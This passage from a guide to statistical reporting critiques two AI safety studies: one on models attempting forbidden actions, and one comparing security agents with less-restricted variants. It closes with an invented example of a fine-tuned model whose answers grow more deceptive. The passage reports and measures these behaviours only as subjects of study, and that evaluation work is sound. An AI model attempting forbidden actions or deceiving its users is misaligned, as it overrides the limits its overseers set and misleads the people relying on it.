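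This gives the sources of variation, methods, assumptions and locations that the guidance calls for. Admitting that the normality assumption is doubtful doesn't change the answer from yes to no.

### Eighteen comparisons and correlated runs

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) handles several of the same problems well. The study tested whether six AI models attempt forbidden actions under three sets of instructions. Its main table gives each rate with its interval, and the caption says that these are 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals and that each rate is based on about 756 runs.

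The study compares three sets of instructions in pairs for each of six models, which makes 18 comparisons. The paper divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 18, which gives about 0.0028. All 18 differences pass the original threshold and 16 pass the stricter one. Cartagena and Teixeira name the two that fail and give their P values, 0.007 and 0.017. They label their unplanned analyses exploratory.

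They also acknowledge that their standard errors are too small, because they ran each test configuration three times and repeated runs tend to agree. To check whether this changes their results, they keep one randomly chosen run per configuration, about 84 per group, and test again. Thirteen of the 16 differences remain significant across 100 random selections, and the three that don't are the smallest. Any study with repeated runs can do this check without collecting new data.

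The check covers only the tests. The intervals in the main table still assume that all runs are independent. One model avoided forbidden actions in 31% of runs under neutral instructions, with an interval of 27% to 34%. Those runs came from 84 prompts, each used about nine times. If the model always did the same thing on a given prompt, the interval would be about 22% to 42%.

Two smaller errors show why authors should reread their own statistics before submitting:

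- The paper puts the number of runs per group at about 252 when it discusses its tests, but the published P values fit about 756. For the difference between 80% and 74%, the paper gives a P value of 0.007. With 252 runs per group it would be about 0.11.
- One table's caption sends readers to an appendix for its confidence intervals, but the intervals in that appendix are for a different measure.

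### Pairing by task and seed

A study that compares two models on the same tasks can pair the results. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) compares standard models with modified versions that have fewer restrictions. It uses 30 computer security tasks and five seeds per task, which gives 150 pairs of runs for each pair of models. The seeds control only the test runs, so the results don't show how much a model would vary if retrained.

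For the largest model, the modified version succeeded in 21 runs and the standard version in one. McNemar's exact test uses only the pairs in which one version succeeded and the other failed, and calculates how often chance would split them at least as unevenly as observed. The P value of 0.000011 corresponds to a 21-to-1 split.

That test treats the five seeds for a task as independent, so David and Gervais added a second test. The second test averages the difference within each task, then randomly flips the signs of the 30 averages to see how often chance gives a gap as large. For the same 13.3-point gap, it gives a P value of 0.024, more than 2,000 times larger than the first. The result is still significant, but a paper that gave only the first P value would have exaggerated the evidence.

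The difference is even clearer in a control experiment with eight coding tasks. The modified version succeeded in 15 of 40 runs and the standard version in none. McNemar's test on the runs would give a P value of about 0.00006, but the test by task gives 0.25. That value is possible only if all 15 successes came from three tasks, each solved with all five seeds. The versions therefore differed on only three tasks, so the 40 runs are weaker evidence than they appear to be.

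David and Gervais also keep their four pairs of models separate instead of pooling them, because the pairs differ in too many ways. Their reporting is weaker elsewhere. A figure caption mentions bootstrap 95% intervals without stating whether they resampled runs or tasks. One of the plotted models succeeded in 0 of 150 runs, and resampling 150 failures can only produce failures, so that model's interval has zero width. The text also gives a kappa of 0.35 for agreement between two LLM reviewers on one kind of label, but the table lists 0.35 as the raw agreement and 0.21 as kappa.

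In the invented study, pairing the two models' results by question would give a more precise estimate of what the fine-tuning changed. Suppose the original model answers the same eight questions, and the judge flags 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5 and 7% of its answers, for a mean of 3%. The fine-tuned model's mean is 9 points higher. Treating the two models' question rates as separate samples gives this increase a standard error of 4.5 points. The differences by question are 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 8, 15 and 33 points, and their mean has a standard error of 3.8 points. The paired standard error is smaller because questions with high flag rates for one model also tend to have high rates for the other.

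The paired t interval runs from about 0 to 18 points and only just excludes zero. Flipping the signs gives a P value of 0.008, since all eight differences are positive and only 2 of the 256 possible sign patterns are as extreme. The evidence that this model became more deceptive on questions like these is therefore fairly good, but the size of the increase is very uncertain. The researchers could write:

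> The flagged rate rose on all eight questions after fine-tuning, by 9 points on average (paired 95% t interval 0 to 18, approximate; sign-flip test by question, P = 0.008). The comparison covers one training run.
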